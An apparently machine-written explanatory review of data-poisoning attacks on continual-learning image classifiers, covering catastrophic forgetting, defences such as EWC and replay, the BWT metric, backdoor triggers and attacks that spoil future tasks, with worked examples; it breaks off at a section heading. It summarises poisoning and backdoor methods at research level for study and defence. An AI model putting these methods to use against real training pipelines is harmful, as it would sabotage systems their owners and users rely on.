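# Attacks on what a continual learner already knows: the attacker's goals, access, stealth and transfer

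## Learning tasks in sequence, and the standard attacks on learned models

Continual learning means training one machine-learning model on a sequence of tasks whose data distributions differ, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. The model should learn each new task and still perform the old ones. When artificial neural networks are trained on a new task, however, their accuracy on earlier ones tends to collapse. Most research on continual learning aims to prevent this collapse. A smaller and more recent body of work studies attackers who want to cause it by tampering with the training data, preferably without anyone noticing until the old tasks fail.

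A home robot, for example, names the objects in front of its camera, and its maker trains it in the kitchen, then the living room, then the bedroom. Each room is a task. During training in the bedroom, the bedroom is the new task, and the kitchen and living room are old tasks. The version of the model after training in each room is a stage, so three rooms give three stages. The maker deletes each room's pictures once training there ends, perhaps because storage is short or because the family does not want a company to keep photographs of its home.

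The obvious remedy is to keep every picture and retrain on all the rooms whenever a new one is added. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) report that companies often do something close to this, retraining whole networks from scratch, which takes a lot of computation. Continual learning aims to avoid that computation and to let devices learn where they are used.

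The robot is only an illustration, and nearly all the experiments use small image classifiers and a few standard data sets, mainly MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes).

### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its parameters. Training on bedroom pictures adjusts those numbers to reduce errors only on bedroom pictures, so it tends to move them away from the values that worked for kitchen pictures. Forgetting is the resulting loss of accuracy on an old task after training on later ones.

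McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found that even a little training on new data made simple networks forget drastically, far worse than anything seen in people. McCloskey and Cohen called this "catastrophic". Hinton and colleagues had supposed in 1986 that the many small adjustments would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, as van de Ven and colleagues recount. A lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting, because the same network can learn both tasks if engineers interleave the examples.

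Stability is a model's ability to retain old tasks, plasticity is its ability to learn new ones, and the two conflict. If the maker freezes every parameter after the robot learns the kitchen, its kitchen accuracy never drops, but it can't learn the bedroom. Letting every parameter change freely allows the robot to learn the bedroom well, but its kitchen accuracy collapses. Average accuracy can fail to distinguish these outcomes, because a network with 100% on the first task and 0% on the second has the same average as a network with those figures reversed.

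### Three settings

Continual learning problems also differ in what changes from one task to the next and in whether the model is given the task's identity at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) uses these differences to sort the problems into three settings of increasing difficulty.

| Setting | What changes between tasks | Task identity at test time | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
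| Task-incremental | The task itself, often with its own set of classes | Known | An app tells the robot which room it is in, and it chooses among that room's objects only |
| Domain-incremental | The look of the inputs; the question and the possible answers stay the same | Unknown, and the model need not infer it | In every room the robot answers one question, whether the floor is clear, over tiles, then carpet, then floorboards |
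| Class-incremental | New classes arrive with each task | Unknown, and the model must infer it | The robot chooses among all the object names from all the rooms, with no hint about the room |

Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, can serve all three settings. In the task-incremental version, the model is given the pair and classifies the image as one of its two digits, such as 0 or 1. In the domain-incremental version, it classifies the digit as even or odd without being given the pair. In the class-incremental version, it must choose among all ten digits.

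When the task identity is known, engineers can largely avoid forgetting by giving each room its own output layer, or eliminate it by giving each room its own network. The difficulty is then to outperform separate networks without wasting memory. Class-incremental learning is hard because the kettle and the pillow never appear in the same round of training, so the model gets no direct practice in telling them apart. *Three types of incremental learning* attributes past difficulty in comparing methods to the lack of a common framework. The same caution applies to attacks, since a success in one setting may not carry over to another.

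Attack papers also use these labels inconsistently. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023), a study of poisoning, uses "task-incremental" for a setting where the classes differ between tasks and the model gets no task identity at test time. This is class-incremental learning in the scheme above.

All three settings usually have sharp boundaries between tasks, although real data may drift gradually. Many methods depend on these boundaries because they refresh a memory or save a copy of the model at each one.

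### Penalizing change

Regularization-based methods limit forgetting by making it expensive to change the parameters that mattered for old tasks. Training works by driving down a number called the loss, which measures the model's errors. These methods add a second term to it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $I_i$ is an estimate of how important that parameter is for the old tasks. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between stability and plasticity, so a larger $\lambda$ means more retention and less new learning. If bedroom training moves two parameters by 0.1 each, one with importance 50 and the other with importance 0.5, the penalty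 is $0.5\lambda$ on the first and $0.005\lambda$ on the second. Training will therefore mostly change the second parameter, which matters less for the kitchen.

The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare to tying each parameter to its old value with a spring. (They write $\lambda/2$ where the formula above has $\lambda$, which only rescales the constant.) Each spring's stiffness comes from the Fisher information, which, near the old solution, matches how sharply the old task's loss curves upward as the parameter moves. The approach relies on large networks having many parameter settings that perform equally well, so that a good solution for the new task probably lies close to the old one.

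Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels of every image shuffled in a different fixed order. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell steeply as soon as the second began. Penalizing changes to all parameters equally slowed the fall, but the network then could not learn the second task properly. When the penalty on each parameter was set by its importance to the first task, the network learned the second task and kept the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found much less forgetting than with ordinary training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

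Van de Ven and colleagues consider it very hard to estimate parameter importance correctly, because the relation between a network's parameters and its behaviour is so tangled. They also note that methods that penalize changes to important parameters often struggle in class-incremental problems. The penalty does not measure accuracy on old tasks. It keeps certain parameters near their old values, and whether the network still performs the old tasks well depends on whether those were the right parameters to protect.

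### Replaying the past

Replay addresses forgetting more directly, by mixing examples of old tasks into training on the new one. In stored replay, the maker keeps a small selection of kitchen and living-room pictures in a memory buffer and adds the loss on those pictures to the loss on the bedroom pictures. A small selection can be enough because learning something for the first time usually takes more data than remembering it.

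Stored examples can also constrain parameter updates. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, compare each proposed update with the direction that would reduce the loss on each old task's stored examples. If the update would raise the loss on any old task, they replace it with the nearest update that would not. On a sequence of 20 tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, final average accuracy rose from 48.7% to 65.4% when the buffer grew from 200 memory slots to 5,120.

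Generative replay does away with the stored pictures. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, train two networks side by side: a generator, which produces imitations of past inputs, and a solver, which does the classifying. When a new task arrives, the generator supplies imitation inputs from old tasks, the previous solver labels them, and a new solver trains on the mixture:

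$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+(1-r)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generated}}(\theta)$$

The fraction $r$ is the weight on real data from the new task. Liu and Ditzler give $1/\tau$ as the typical choice at task number $\tau$. For the robot's third room, this puts a third of the weight on real data from the bedroom and two thirds on imitations of the earlier rooms. The generator then trains on the same mixture to prepare for the next task.

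This approach doesn't require keeping the old data, which matters where storage or privacy rules it out. The imitations can be good enough to preserve most of the accuracy. Shin and colleagues trained one solver on real MNIST digits and then four more in succession, each only on what its predecessor's generator and solver supplied. Accuracy fell from 98.81% for the first solver to 98.56% for the last. Replacing the imitations with random noise did nothing to prevent forgetting. But MNIST is an easy case, and decent generators are much harder to train on complex images, especially when they must also learn task by task. The old solver's mistakes also become training labels for the new one.

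### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of forgetting across a whole sequence is backward transfer (BWT), from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$ has finished. For $T$ tasks,

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

BWT is the average change in accuracy on old tasks from when the model learned each one to the end of training. Negative values mean forgetting, while positive values mean that later tasks helped earlier ones, which happens but is hard to achieve.

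Suppose the robot scores 90% on the kitchen, 92% on the living room and 91% on the bedroom, each measured just after training in that room. At the end the kitchen stands at 80% and the living room at 88%. Then

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{(80-90)+(88-92)}{2}=\frac{-10-4}{2}=-7$$

percentage points. The bedroom's 91% does not enter, because no training follows it. The average also conceals how the damage is spread. A robot that lost 14 points on the kitchen and none on the living room would have the same BWT of −7, and its owner might well feel differently about it.

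Papers compute BWT in different ways. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on continual learning for malware analysis, averages over every pair of an earlier and a later task, so intermediate accuracies count too. If the robot's accuracy on the kitchen had been 86% after it learned the living room, the three changes would be −4, −10 and −4, and BWT would be −6. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) adapts the idea to language models whose external memory changes while their parameters stay fixed, and measures the change after a set number of updates. With one update, the robot's result would be −4. The same robot can therefore have three different scores, so comparing attacks across papers requires first checking which one each paper reports.

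BWT can also be strongly negative without an attack. On a sequence of rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured a BWT of −0.08 (−8 points) for an unprotected network after one pass through each task's data, and −0.40 after five passes. With EWC, BWT improved from −0.19 after one pass to −0.11 after five. The damage an attack does is the difference between the poisoned run and a clean run of the same learner with the same training schedule.

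### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The standard terms for attacks distinguish them mainly by when the attacker acts. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at test time so that a trained, fixed model misclassifies it. For example, the attacker alters an image of a mug very slightly, and the robot calls it a shoe. The attack does not change the model's parameters, so the robot still classifies the unaltered image correctly.

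Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

The original input is $x$, its correct label is $y$, and $J$ is the model's loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss. The formula keeps only that direction and moves each pixel up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. This is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.03, a pixel at 0.50 becomes 0.53 or 0.47. Ordinary training also uses gradients of the loss, but it changes the parameters to lower the loss.

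Such small changes work because they add up across many pixels. For a purely linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a stronger network's to 89.4%, on digits that people can still read. A change too small to see also altered the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave a photograph.

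The iterated form, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and moving the result back inside the budget whenever it leaves. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats it as the more powerful adversary. Both forms apply to continual learners without modification, and *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025) uses both.

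A poisoning attack changes the training data to make the model perform poorly overall, make errors on a few chosen inputs or, if it is a continual learner, forget. The crudest version supplies wrong labels. Clean-label poisoning alters the inputs but keeps their correct labels, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), considers this a realistic assumption when someone other than the attacker labels the data. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a shared scanning service, but antivirus software assigns the label.

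Poisoning is harder to carry out than evasion because the attacker needs access to the training process. A model that keeps learning from incoming data gives attackers that access repeatedly. NIST lists three documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day of conversation. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-identical ransomware samples to the scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified that family of ransomware. In all three cases, the attackers relied on the system updating itself after release. The cases show that this access exists outside the laboratory. But each system did one job on a changing stream of data, without a sequence of separate tasks, so the cases don't show that anyone has used this access to make a system forget an old task.

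A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker might add pictures of mugs with a small yellow sticker, labelled "shoe", to the training set. The robot then recognizes ordinary mugs but misnames any mug with the sticker. NIST describes an early image experiment from 2017 in which the attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. To use a backdoor, an attacker usually needs to influence both the training data, to plant the pattern, and the test input, to display it.

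### Threat models

How serious an attack is depends on what the attacker needed to carry it out. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Goals include making a system useless, making it err in a particular way, and extracting private information. Knowledge ranges from everything about the model (white-box) to little more than its answers (black-box). Capability covers what the attacker can change: training data, labels, test inputs, the model's parameters or the code that trains it.

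In one possible threat model for the robot, the attacker wants kitchen accuracy to fall after the robot has trained in the bedroom. The attacker has the bedroom pictures and knows what type of network the robot uses, but does not have its parameters. The attacker may alter one bedroom picture in a hundred, by no more than $\epsilon$ per pixel, and may not change the labels. An attack that succeeds within these limits is worrying, whereas the same drop in kitchen accuracy would be unsurprising if the attacker could rewrite the parameters at will.

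In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) set out a threat model of this kind for continual learning and separate two goals that arise from the stability–plasticity tension. An attacker can target stability, so that the model fails on old tasks, or plasticity, so that it cannot properly learn the current task or a later one. BWT is a poor guide to an attack on plasticity. If poisoning had held accuracy on the bedroom to 60% instead of 91%, with the other figures unchanged, BWT would still be −7. If it had held accuracy on the living room to 70% from the start, and that figure had not changed afterward, BWT would have improved to −5.

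## What it means to attack an old task, and how this differs from evasion

An attacker who wants the home robot to fail in the kitchen can alter what the camera sees there, or alter the bedroom pictures the robot will train on next. Either way, the robot misnames kitchen objects, but the two methods require different things of the attacker and leave the robot in different states. Writing the two aims as optimization problems shows these differences most clearly.

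### Two objectives

In evasion, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to an old-task input that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; J(\theta,\;x_{\text{old}}+\delta,\;y_{\text{old}})$$

The condition under the "max" is the perturbation budget. Training is over, so the parameters $\theta$ are constants.

In old-task poisoning, the attacker changes the new task's training inputs, and the old-task inputs appear in the objective unaltered:

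$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{old}} J\big(\tilde\theta(\delta),\,x,\,y\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \tilde\theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{new}} J(\theta,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

The right-hand part is the maker's ordinary training on the new task, starting from the parameters that fitted the old ones. A regularization-based method adds its penalty there. The attacker never sets $\theta$ directly, but chooses the $\delta_i$ so that the maker's training moves $\theta$ to values that do worse on the old tasks. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) uses this two-level form for its attack on all of a learner's earlier tasks.

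Poisoning is a much harder problem to solve than evasion. An evasion attacker needs the gradient of a fixed network, while a poisoning attacker has to work out how an entire training run would respond to each small change in the data. Abbasi and colleagues consider this intractable for deep networks, so they approximate it. The poisoning objective also contains old-task examples, which the attacker may not have.

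| | Evasion of an old task | Poisoning of an old task |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | An old-task input | The new task's training inputs |
| When | At test time, for each input that should fail | Before or during training on the new task |
| What happens to the parameters | Nothing | Training moves them to worse values for the old task |
| Which old-task inputs can fail | Only the altered ones | Any of them, unaltered |
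| How long the harm lasts | As long as the alteration is present | Until something repairs the parameters |
| Must the attacker touch the old task's inputs? | Yes | No |

To evade the robot in the kitchen, someone has to keep putting altered objects or images in front of its camera, whereas a poisoner needs access to the bedroom pictures only once and never has to enter the kitchen. The harm from poisoning is also harder to undo than it would be for an ordinary classifier, because the maker has deleted the kitchen pictures and can't train on them again. If the maker kept a copy of the robot's previous stage, going back to it restores what the robot knew about the kitchen but loses everything it learned in the bedroom.

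The table describes the attacker's aim, but an attacker can do damage without solving the optimization problem. Some of the poisoning described below consists only of blurring pictures or swapping labels.

### A model with two weights

A model with two weights shows how altered new-task data can damage an old task. It predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. Each task is a single example with label 1, with input $(1,0)$ for the old task and $(0,1)$ for the new one. Training on the new task starts at weights $(1,0)$, which fit the old task exactly, and makes the smallest weight change that fits the new task.

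"Smallest change" is a realistic rule for a linear model. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use the fact that gradient descent, run to convergence on a linear model with more weights than the task needs, arrives at the solution closest to where it started. For a task with one example $(x,y)$, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{y-w_{\text{old}}\cdot x}{\|x\|^2}\;x$$

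so the weights always move along the direction of the new input. On clean data that direction is $(0,1)$. The first weight stays at 1, the second rises from 0 to 1, and the model fits both tasks.

The attacker changes the new input to $(-0.2,1)$ but not its label. (These inputs aren't pixels, so they can be negative.) The starting weights predict $-0.2$, which is 1.2 short of the label, and the squared length of the input is 1.04. The update is therefore $1.2/1.04\approx1.15$ times $(-0.2,1)$, and the weights become about $(0.77,1.15)$. The model now fits its training data perfectly, but it predicts 0.77 on the unaltered old input $(1,0)$.

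| | Weights | Error on the training example | Error on the old input, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| New input changed to (−0.2, 1) | (0.77, 1.15) | 0 | 0.23 |
| The same change, with the first weight protected | (0.98, 1.20) | 0 | 0.02 |
| Evasion of the clean model, $\epsilon=0.2$ | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 (0.4 while the input is altered) |

The errors are absolute differences between prediction and label.

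The harm comes from the overlap between the two inputs. The clean inputs are at right angles, so learning one can't disturb the other. The attacker tilts the new input until the angle between the two lines is about 79 degrees, and the weight change then has a component along the old input, which alters the old task's prediction. Evron and colleagues prove that, for two tasks in a linear model, training on the second leaves the first intact for every possible labelling exactly when all the angles between the tasks' inputs are 0 or 90 degrees. After one pass through both tasks, intermediate angles are the most prone to forgetting. The direction of the tilt matters as well. Changing the new input to $(+0.2,1)$ gives an old-task error of only 0.15, because the starting weights already predict 0.2 for that input and so need to change less.

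For the protected case, suppose training penalizes each squared change to the first weight ten times as heavily as the same change to the second. The smallest penalty that still fits the poisoned example then comes from changing almost only the second weight, and the old-task error falls to about 0.02. Regularization-based methods try to protect important weights in this way, and importance is trivial to estimate here because the old task depends only on the first weight. On the clean new input $(0,1)$, however, the protection raises the poisoned model's error from 0.15 to 0.20, so it moves some of the damage from the old task to the new one.

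To evade the clean model with a budget of 0.2 per coordinate, the attacker instead changes the old input from $(1,0)$ to $(0.8,-0.2)$, which lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.6. This error of 0.4 is larger than the poisoner's 0.23, and larger than the roughly 0.35 that the poisoner can cause by changing both coordinates, using $(-0.2,0.8)$. But the evasion error disappears when the attacker stops altering the input, while the poisoned model still makes its error on every clean copy of the old input.

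The sizes of these errors mean little because the model fits one example per task exactly, unlike a deep network trained on thousands of images. In both cases, though, changing one task's inputs can alter, through training, a parameter that another task depends on.

### Choosing what should fail

The poisoning objective above sums the loss over every old task. An attacker with a different goal would maximize something else, and the robot's owner would see a different failure.

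NIST distinguishes attacks on availability, which stop users from getting reliable service, from attacks on integrity, which make the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. Degrading performance on all old tasks, which is the goal of *BrainWash*, is an availability attack. The attacker wants the robot to become useless in the rooms it knew and doesn't care which wrong names it gives.

Degrading one old task takes more restraint. To make the robot fail only in the kitchen, the attacker has to raise the kitchen loss while keeping the living-room loss low, since an owner who sees it fail everywhere will send it back. This aim dates back to at least 2021, when it appeared in the title of *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*. BWT changes little under such an attack when there are many old tasks. With nine, a 40-point drop in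 accuracy on one task lowers BWT by only 4.4 points.

An attacker may also want the robot to call a particular thing by a particular wrong name. This is an integrity attack, and the usual tool is a backdoor. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, gave an early demonstration on five tasks made from MNIST by shuffling pixels, with a small network protected by EWC. They did not change the first task's training data. In each of the four later tasks, they added mislabelled pictures carrying a small grey square, equal to 1% of the training data. The model then classified many first-task digits as "0" when they carried the square.

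Their results show why this kind of backdoor is partly an evasion attack. Accuracy on clean first-task pictures was 98.0% after the attack, against 97.8% without it. When half of the first-task test pictures carried the square, accuracy fell to 68.6%, which implies about 39% on the marked pictures. Umer and colleagues call this forgetting and note that the attacker can control how much occurs by choosing how many test pictures to mark. But the network had forgotten nothing on unmarked pictures. The attacker poisoned a later task's training data to reach the old task, but also had to alter the old task's inputs at test time, as in evasion.

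In the rest of this discussion, damage to an old task means lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Without that condition, any successful evasion attack would count as forgetting.

### Spoiling tasks that have not arrived

The remaining goal is to stop the model from learning a later task. For example, if the robot's maker has announced that the garage comes next, the attacker might alter the bedroom pictures so that the robot learns the garage poorly.

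*Catastrophic Learning*, published in August 2026, studies this goal. Kluss and Bunzel call the altered data "learning blockers" and test six ways of making them. They split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into ten tasks each, with one class per task. They report 4,480 simulations, although their breakdown adds up to 4,500. Half of the runs used clean data for comparison.

Two of the six attacks swap entire sets of labels or pictures between tasks. In label exchange, the attacker gives every picture in one task the label of a class that will arrive later. For example, the model might train on pictures of 2s labeled "9" before it sees real 9s. In tensor exchange, the attacker keeps the earlier task's label and replaces its pictures with pictures of the later class. Neither attack requires knowledge of the model.

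The four subtler attacks use a copy of the model to compute small perturbations. An "attraction" attack pulls the pictures towards another task's label, and a "repulsion" attack pushes them away from it. The attacker can apply either one to the task they want to fail ("coincident" in Kluss and Bunzel's terms) or to the task before it ("preceding").

Label exchange on MNIST had the largest effect, lowering accuracy on the later digit for every pairing of tasks, by up to 62%. The learner was iCaRL, which stores some examples and classifies a picture by the closest class average. Tensor exchange on the same data lowered accuracy by up to 60% when the attacker poisoned the first task to harm the last. It did less harm when the two tasks were closer together. On CIFAR-10, label exchange lowered accuracy by up to 40% with DER, a method that adds new feature-extracting layers for each task and freezes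 the old ones.

In those attacks, every picture of a task is plainly wrong, and a person who opened the folder would notice. The perturbations are hard to see, but they did little harm to future tasks. The attraction-preceding attack left DER's accuracy on the later task unchanged. With ER-ACE, a replay method, accuracy fell marginally in five of eight cases and rose by more than 20% in one. With iCaRL, it rose in five of eight. The repulsion-preceding attack lowered later accuracy by at most about 10% and sometimes raised it. Average forgetting under this attack was below zero, meaning that accuracy on old tasks improved. Both coincident attacks drove accuracy on the victim task close to zero, but they did so by perturbing that task's own training data, which is ordinary poisoning of the current task. The headline figure of 62% therefore establishes that someone who can relabel a whole task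 can spoil a later one, but it is not evidence that a hidden change to one task can reliably do so.

Better evidence for that came a year earlier from *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025), which measured damage to later tasks. Kluss and Bunzel nevertheless write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had studied attacks on plasticity. The attacker in the 2025 paper sees only one task's data, has no access to the model, and applies standard image corruptions such as blur without changing any labels. In the "bait" version, the attacker corrupts half of the classes in the task. The model can then tell the classes apart by the corruption, without learning as much about what the objects look like.

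One experiment split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and poisoned the third. The learner was LwF (Learning without Forgetting), which stores no old examples and penalizes changes in the model's outputs. At the end of the sequence, accuracy on the two earlier tasks was 43.8%, against 62.3% in the clean run, and accuracy on the two later tasks was 50.2%, against 63.9%. When the same poisoned images were used in a single round of training on all ten classes together, accuracy on the other classes did not drop. The damage therefore depended on learning in sequence, where no clean examples of the other classes are present to limit how far the poisoned images shift the model.

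The harm to later tasks also depended on the method. With EWC instead of LwF, accuracy on later tasks was about a point higher under the bait attack than in the clean run. This comparison isn't very informative, because EWC performed so badly on this sequence even without an attack (11.6% on the earlier tasks). But on CIFAR-100, where EWC learned later tasks reasonably well, the bait attack lowered accuracy on those tasks by less than a point.

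Pawlak and colleagues also found that stronger regularization had mixed effects, unlike in the two-weight model, where it reduced the harm to the old task. When they increased its strength tenfold, the relative drop on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4, while the drop on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1. The drop on earlier tasks probably grew partly because a better-protected model has more old accuracy to lose.

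### Telling an attack from ordinary forgetting

All of these figures come from comparing a poisoned run with a clean one. The robot's clean run had a BWT of −7, because its accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on the kitchen and from 92% to 88% on the living room.

Suppose that an attacker poisons the bedroom pictures and the robot finishes at 55% on the kitchen, 70% on the living room and 90% on the bedroom. The kitchen and living-room training happened before the attack, so the accuracies just after each room are still 90% and 92%. Then

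$$\text{BWT}_{\text{poisoned}}=\frac{(55-90)+(70-92)}{2}=\frac{-35-22}{2}=-28.5$$

and the part due to the attack is the difference between the runs:

$$\text{BWT}_{\text{poisoned}}-\text{BWT}_{\text{clean}}=-28.5-(-7)=-21.5$$

The attack caused 21.5 points of the average forgetting, and the robot would have lost the other 7 anyway. The attack lowered the robot's score by 25 points in the kitchen and 18 in the living room, but by only one point in the bedroom, the newest room. A maker who checks only the bedroom would see 90%, compared with 91% in a clean run.

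The subtraction works because the two runs are identical until the bedroom task. If the attacker had poisoned the living-room pictures too, the robot might have scored 75% on the living room from the start. A fall from 75% to 70% would look like mild forgetting, even though the final accuracy is 18 points below that of the clean run. Comparing the final accuracies directly is safer in such cases. Both runs also need to be repeated several times, since results vary even on identical data. Kluss and Bunzel ran every attacked and clean case ten times for this reason.

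A researcher can do all this because they made the poison and still have the clean data. The robot's maker has only the data that arrived. Even if the maker kept some kitchen test pictures and saw accuracy drop from 90% to 55%, the drop alone wouldn't show whether the data had been poisoned. Ordinary forgetting can be just as large, as it was when Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on rotated digits with no protection against forgetting. For linear models, Evron and colleagues construct sequences of tasks where a single set of weights could solve every task, but a learner that sees each task once forgets almost everything.

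Looking at the parameters doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. An unusually large update may come from a malicious task, or from an honest task correcting a model that earlier attacks had corrupted (Hu and Duan, 2026, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*). A continual learner is supposed to receive data that differ from what came before, and poisoned data can differ in much the same way.

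### Ordinary training and the old task's weak points

Ordinary training may resemble an attack in how it damages an old task as well as in how much. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that training a deep network on a new task, with no attacker involved, tends to push its parameters in the directions that hurt the old task most.

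A "direction" here is a particular combination of changes to all the parameters at once. At the end of old-task training, the old-task loss is near a minimum, so small steps in most directions barely raise it. In a few directions the loss curves up steeply. Peng and colleagues measure how far an update favours those steep directions with a quantity $\alpha$, which compares the damage from the actual update with the average damage from random updates of the same length. A value of 1 means that the update is no worse than random. The increase in old-task loss is then approximately

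$$\tfrac12\;\cdot\;\alpha\;\cdot\;\|\Delta\theta\|^2\;\cdot\;\kappa$$

where $\|\Delta\theta\|$ is the length of the update and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the old-task loss averaged over all directions.

We can check this on the two-weight model. Its old-task loss is $(w_1-1)^2$, which curves only along the first weight, and $\kappa$ is 1. The clean update runs entirely along the second weight, so $\alpha$ is 0 and the old-task loss does not change. The poisoned update has squared length 1.385 and an $\alpha$ of 0.077. The product, $\tfrac12\times0.077\times1.385\times1$, is 0.053, the square of the old-task error of 0.23. The attacker lengthened the update and turned it towards the direction that mattered to the old task.

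A clean update in a deep network can move along the steep directions, unlike the clean update in the small model, even though there are so few of them among millions. Peng and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on one part of CIFAR-100 and then on another. Nearly 10% of the first new-task update lay in the steepest 0.06% of directions, compared with almost none of a random update. The alignment lasted through the 80 steps they tracked and made forgetting about a thousand times worse than random changes of the same size would have. It appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the tasks' data can't be the whole explanation.

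They trace the effect to the parameters learned on the old task. Training tends to produce layers that pass on only a few combinations of their inputs strongly (their weight matrices have low effective rank). The steep directions of the old-task loss depend on those few combinations. The new task's gradients pass through the same layers, which largely confines them to the same small set of directions. The mechanism needs at least two layers, so it can't occur in the two-weight model. The proof covers only networks without nonlinearities, only the first step of new-task training, and only new-task data made by randomly rotating the old task's data. The measurements are broader, but they involve only two tasks and a network with no protection against forgetting.

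This helps a poisoner, because new-task training already moves the model in directions that damage the old task. The attacker only has to make the updates larger or turn them further toward those directions. An attack could also do more damage than ordinary training does, since about 90% of that first update lay outside the steepest directions.

Ordinary training is still not an attack in the sense used here, because nobody chooses the new data to hurt the old task. "Adversarial" describes only where the updates point. The result also doesn't show that poisoning succeeds against a protected learner. Gradient projection methods, which remove the part of each update that would disturb old-task features, cut $\alpha$ from around 1,000 to around 100, and an extension by Peng and colleagues cuts it further. Peng and colleagues tested these methods on clean data only, so whether a poisoner could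 restore the alignment is an open question. The finding is mostly bad news for defenders. Clean training of an unprotected deep network produces updates that point straight at the old task's weak spots, so a defender can't treat such an update as a clear sign of tampering.

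## What the attacker is assumed to know and control

Every poisoning attack needs a way into the training data, but attacks on continual learners differ greatly in what else they require the attacker to know or control. One attacker might be a company that sells bedroom photographs to the robot's maker and knows nothing else about the robot. Another might be an engineer who can copy the robot's current parameters and still has the kitchen pictures on an old drive.

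### Reading and changing the data

The easiest access to get is the ability to add examples to the new task. Anyone who posts pictures where the model's maker collects them has it, and Liu and Ditzler cite an earlier demonstration that poisoning a web-scale data set can cost less than $60. But getting a few pictures into a collection is much easier than controlling most of it. Changing pictures already in the training set requires write access, which a data supplier has. Kluss and Bunzel also mention a malicious employee and an intruder on the database server.

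An attacker who computes a perturbation for each picture needs access to the task's data before training starts. In BrainWash, Abbasi and colleagues assume the attacker has all the clean data for the coming task. This assumption holds for a data supplier but not for a stranger who posts pictures online.

Access to old-task data is harder to judge. The maker deletes the kitchen pictures, but whoever supplied them may keep them, so an attacker can have data that the defender no longer has. *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li and Ditzler, 2022) describes a forerunner of PACOL whose attacker has all of the old task's data. PACOL's weaker attackers have only a separate sample from the same task, which for the robot would mean pictures of other people's kitchens. Almost anyone could collect those, but a sample of a hospital's scans would be much harder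 to get. BrainWash needs no old data because it reconstructs rough substitutes from the model's parameters.

An attacker who wants to spoil a later task also needs to know something about that task. Kluss and Bunzel assume the attacker has one task's data and at least one label from another. They argue this is plausible because a system's purpose often reveals what it will learn next, and the data may already exist.

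### Access to the model

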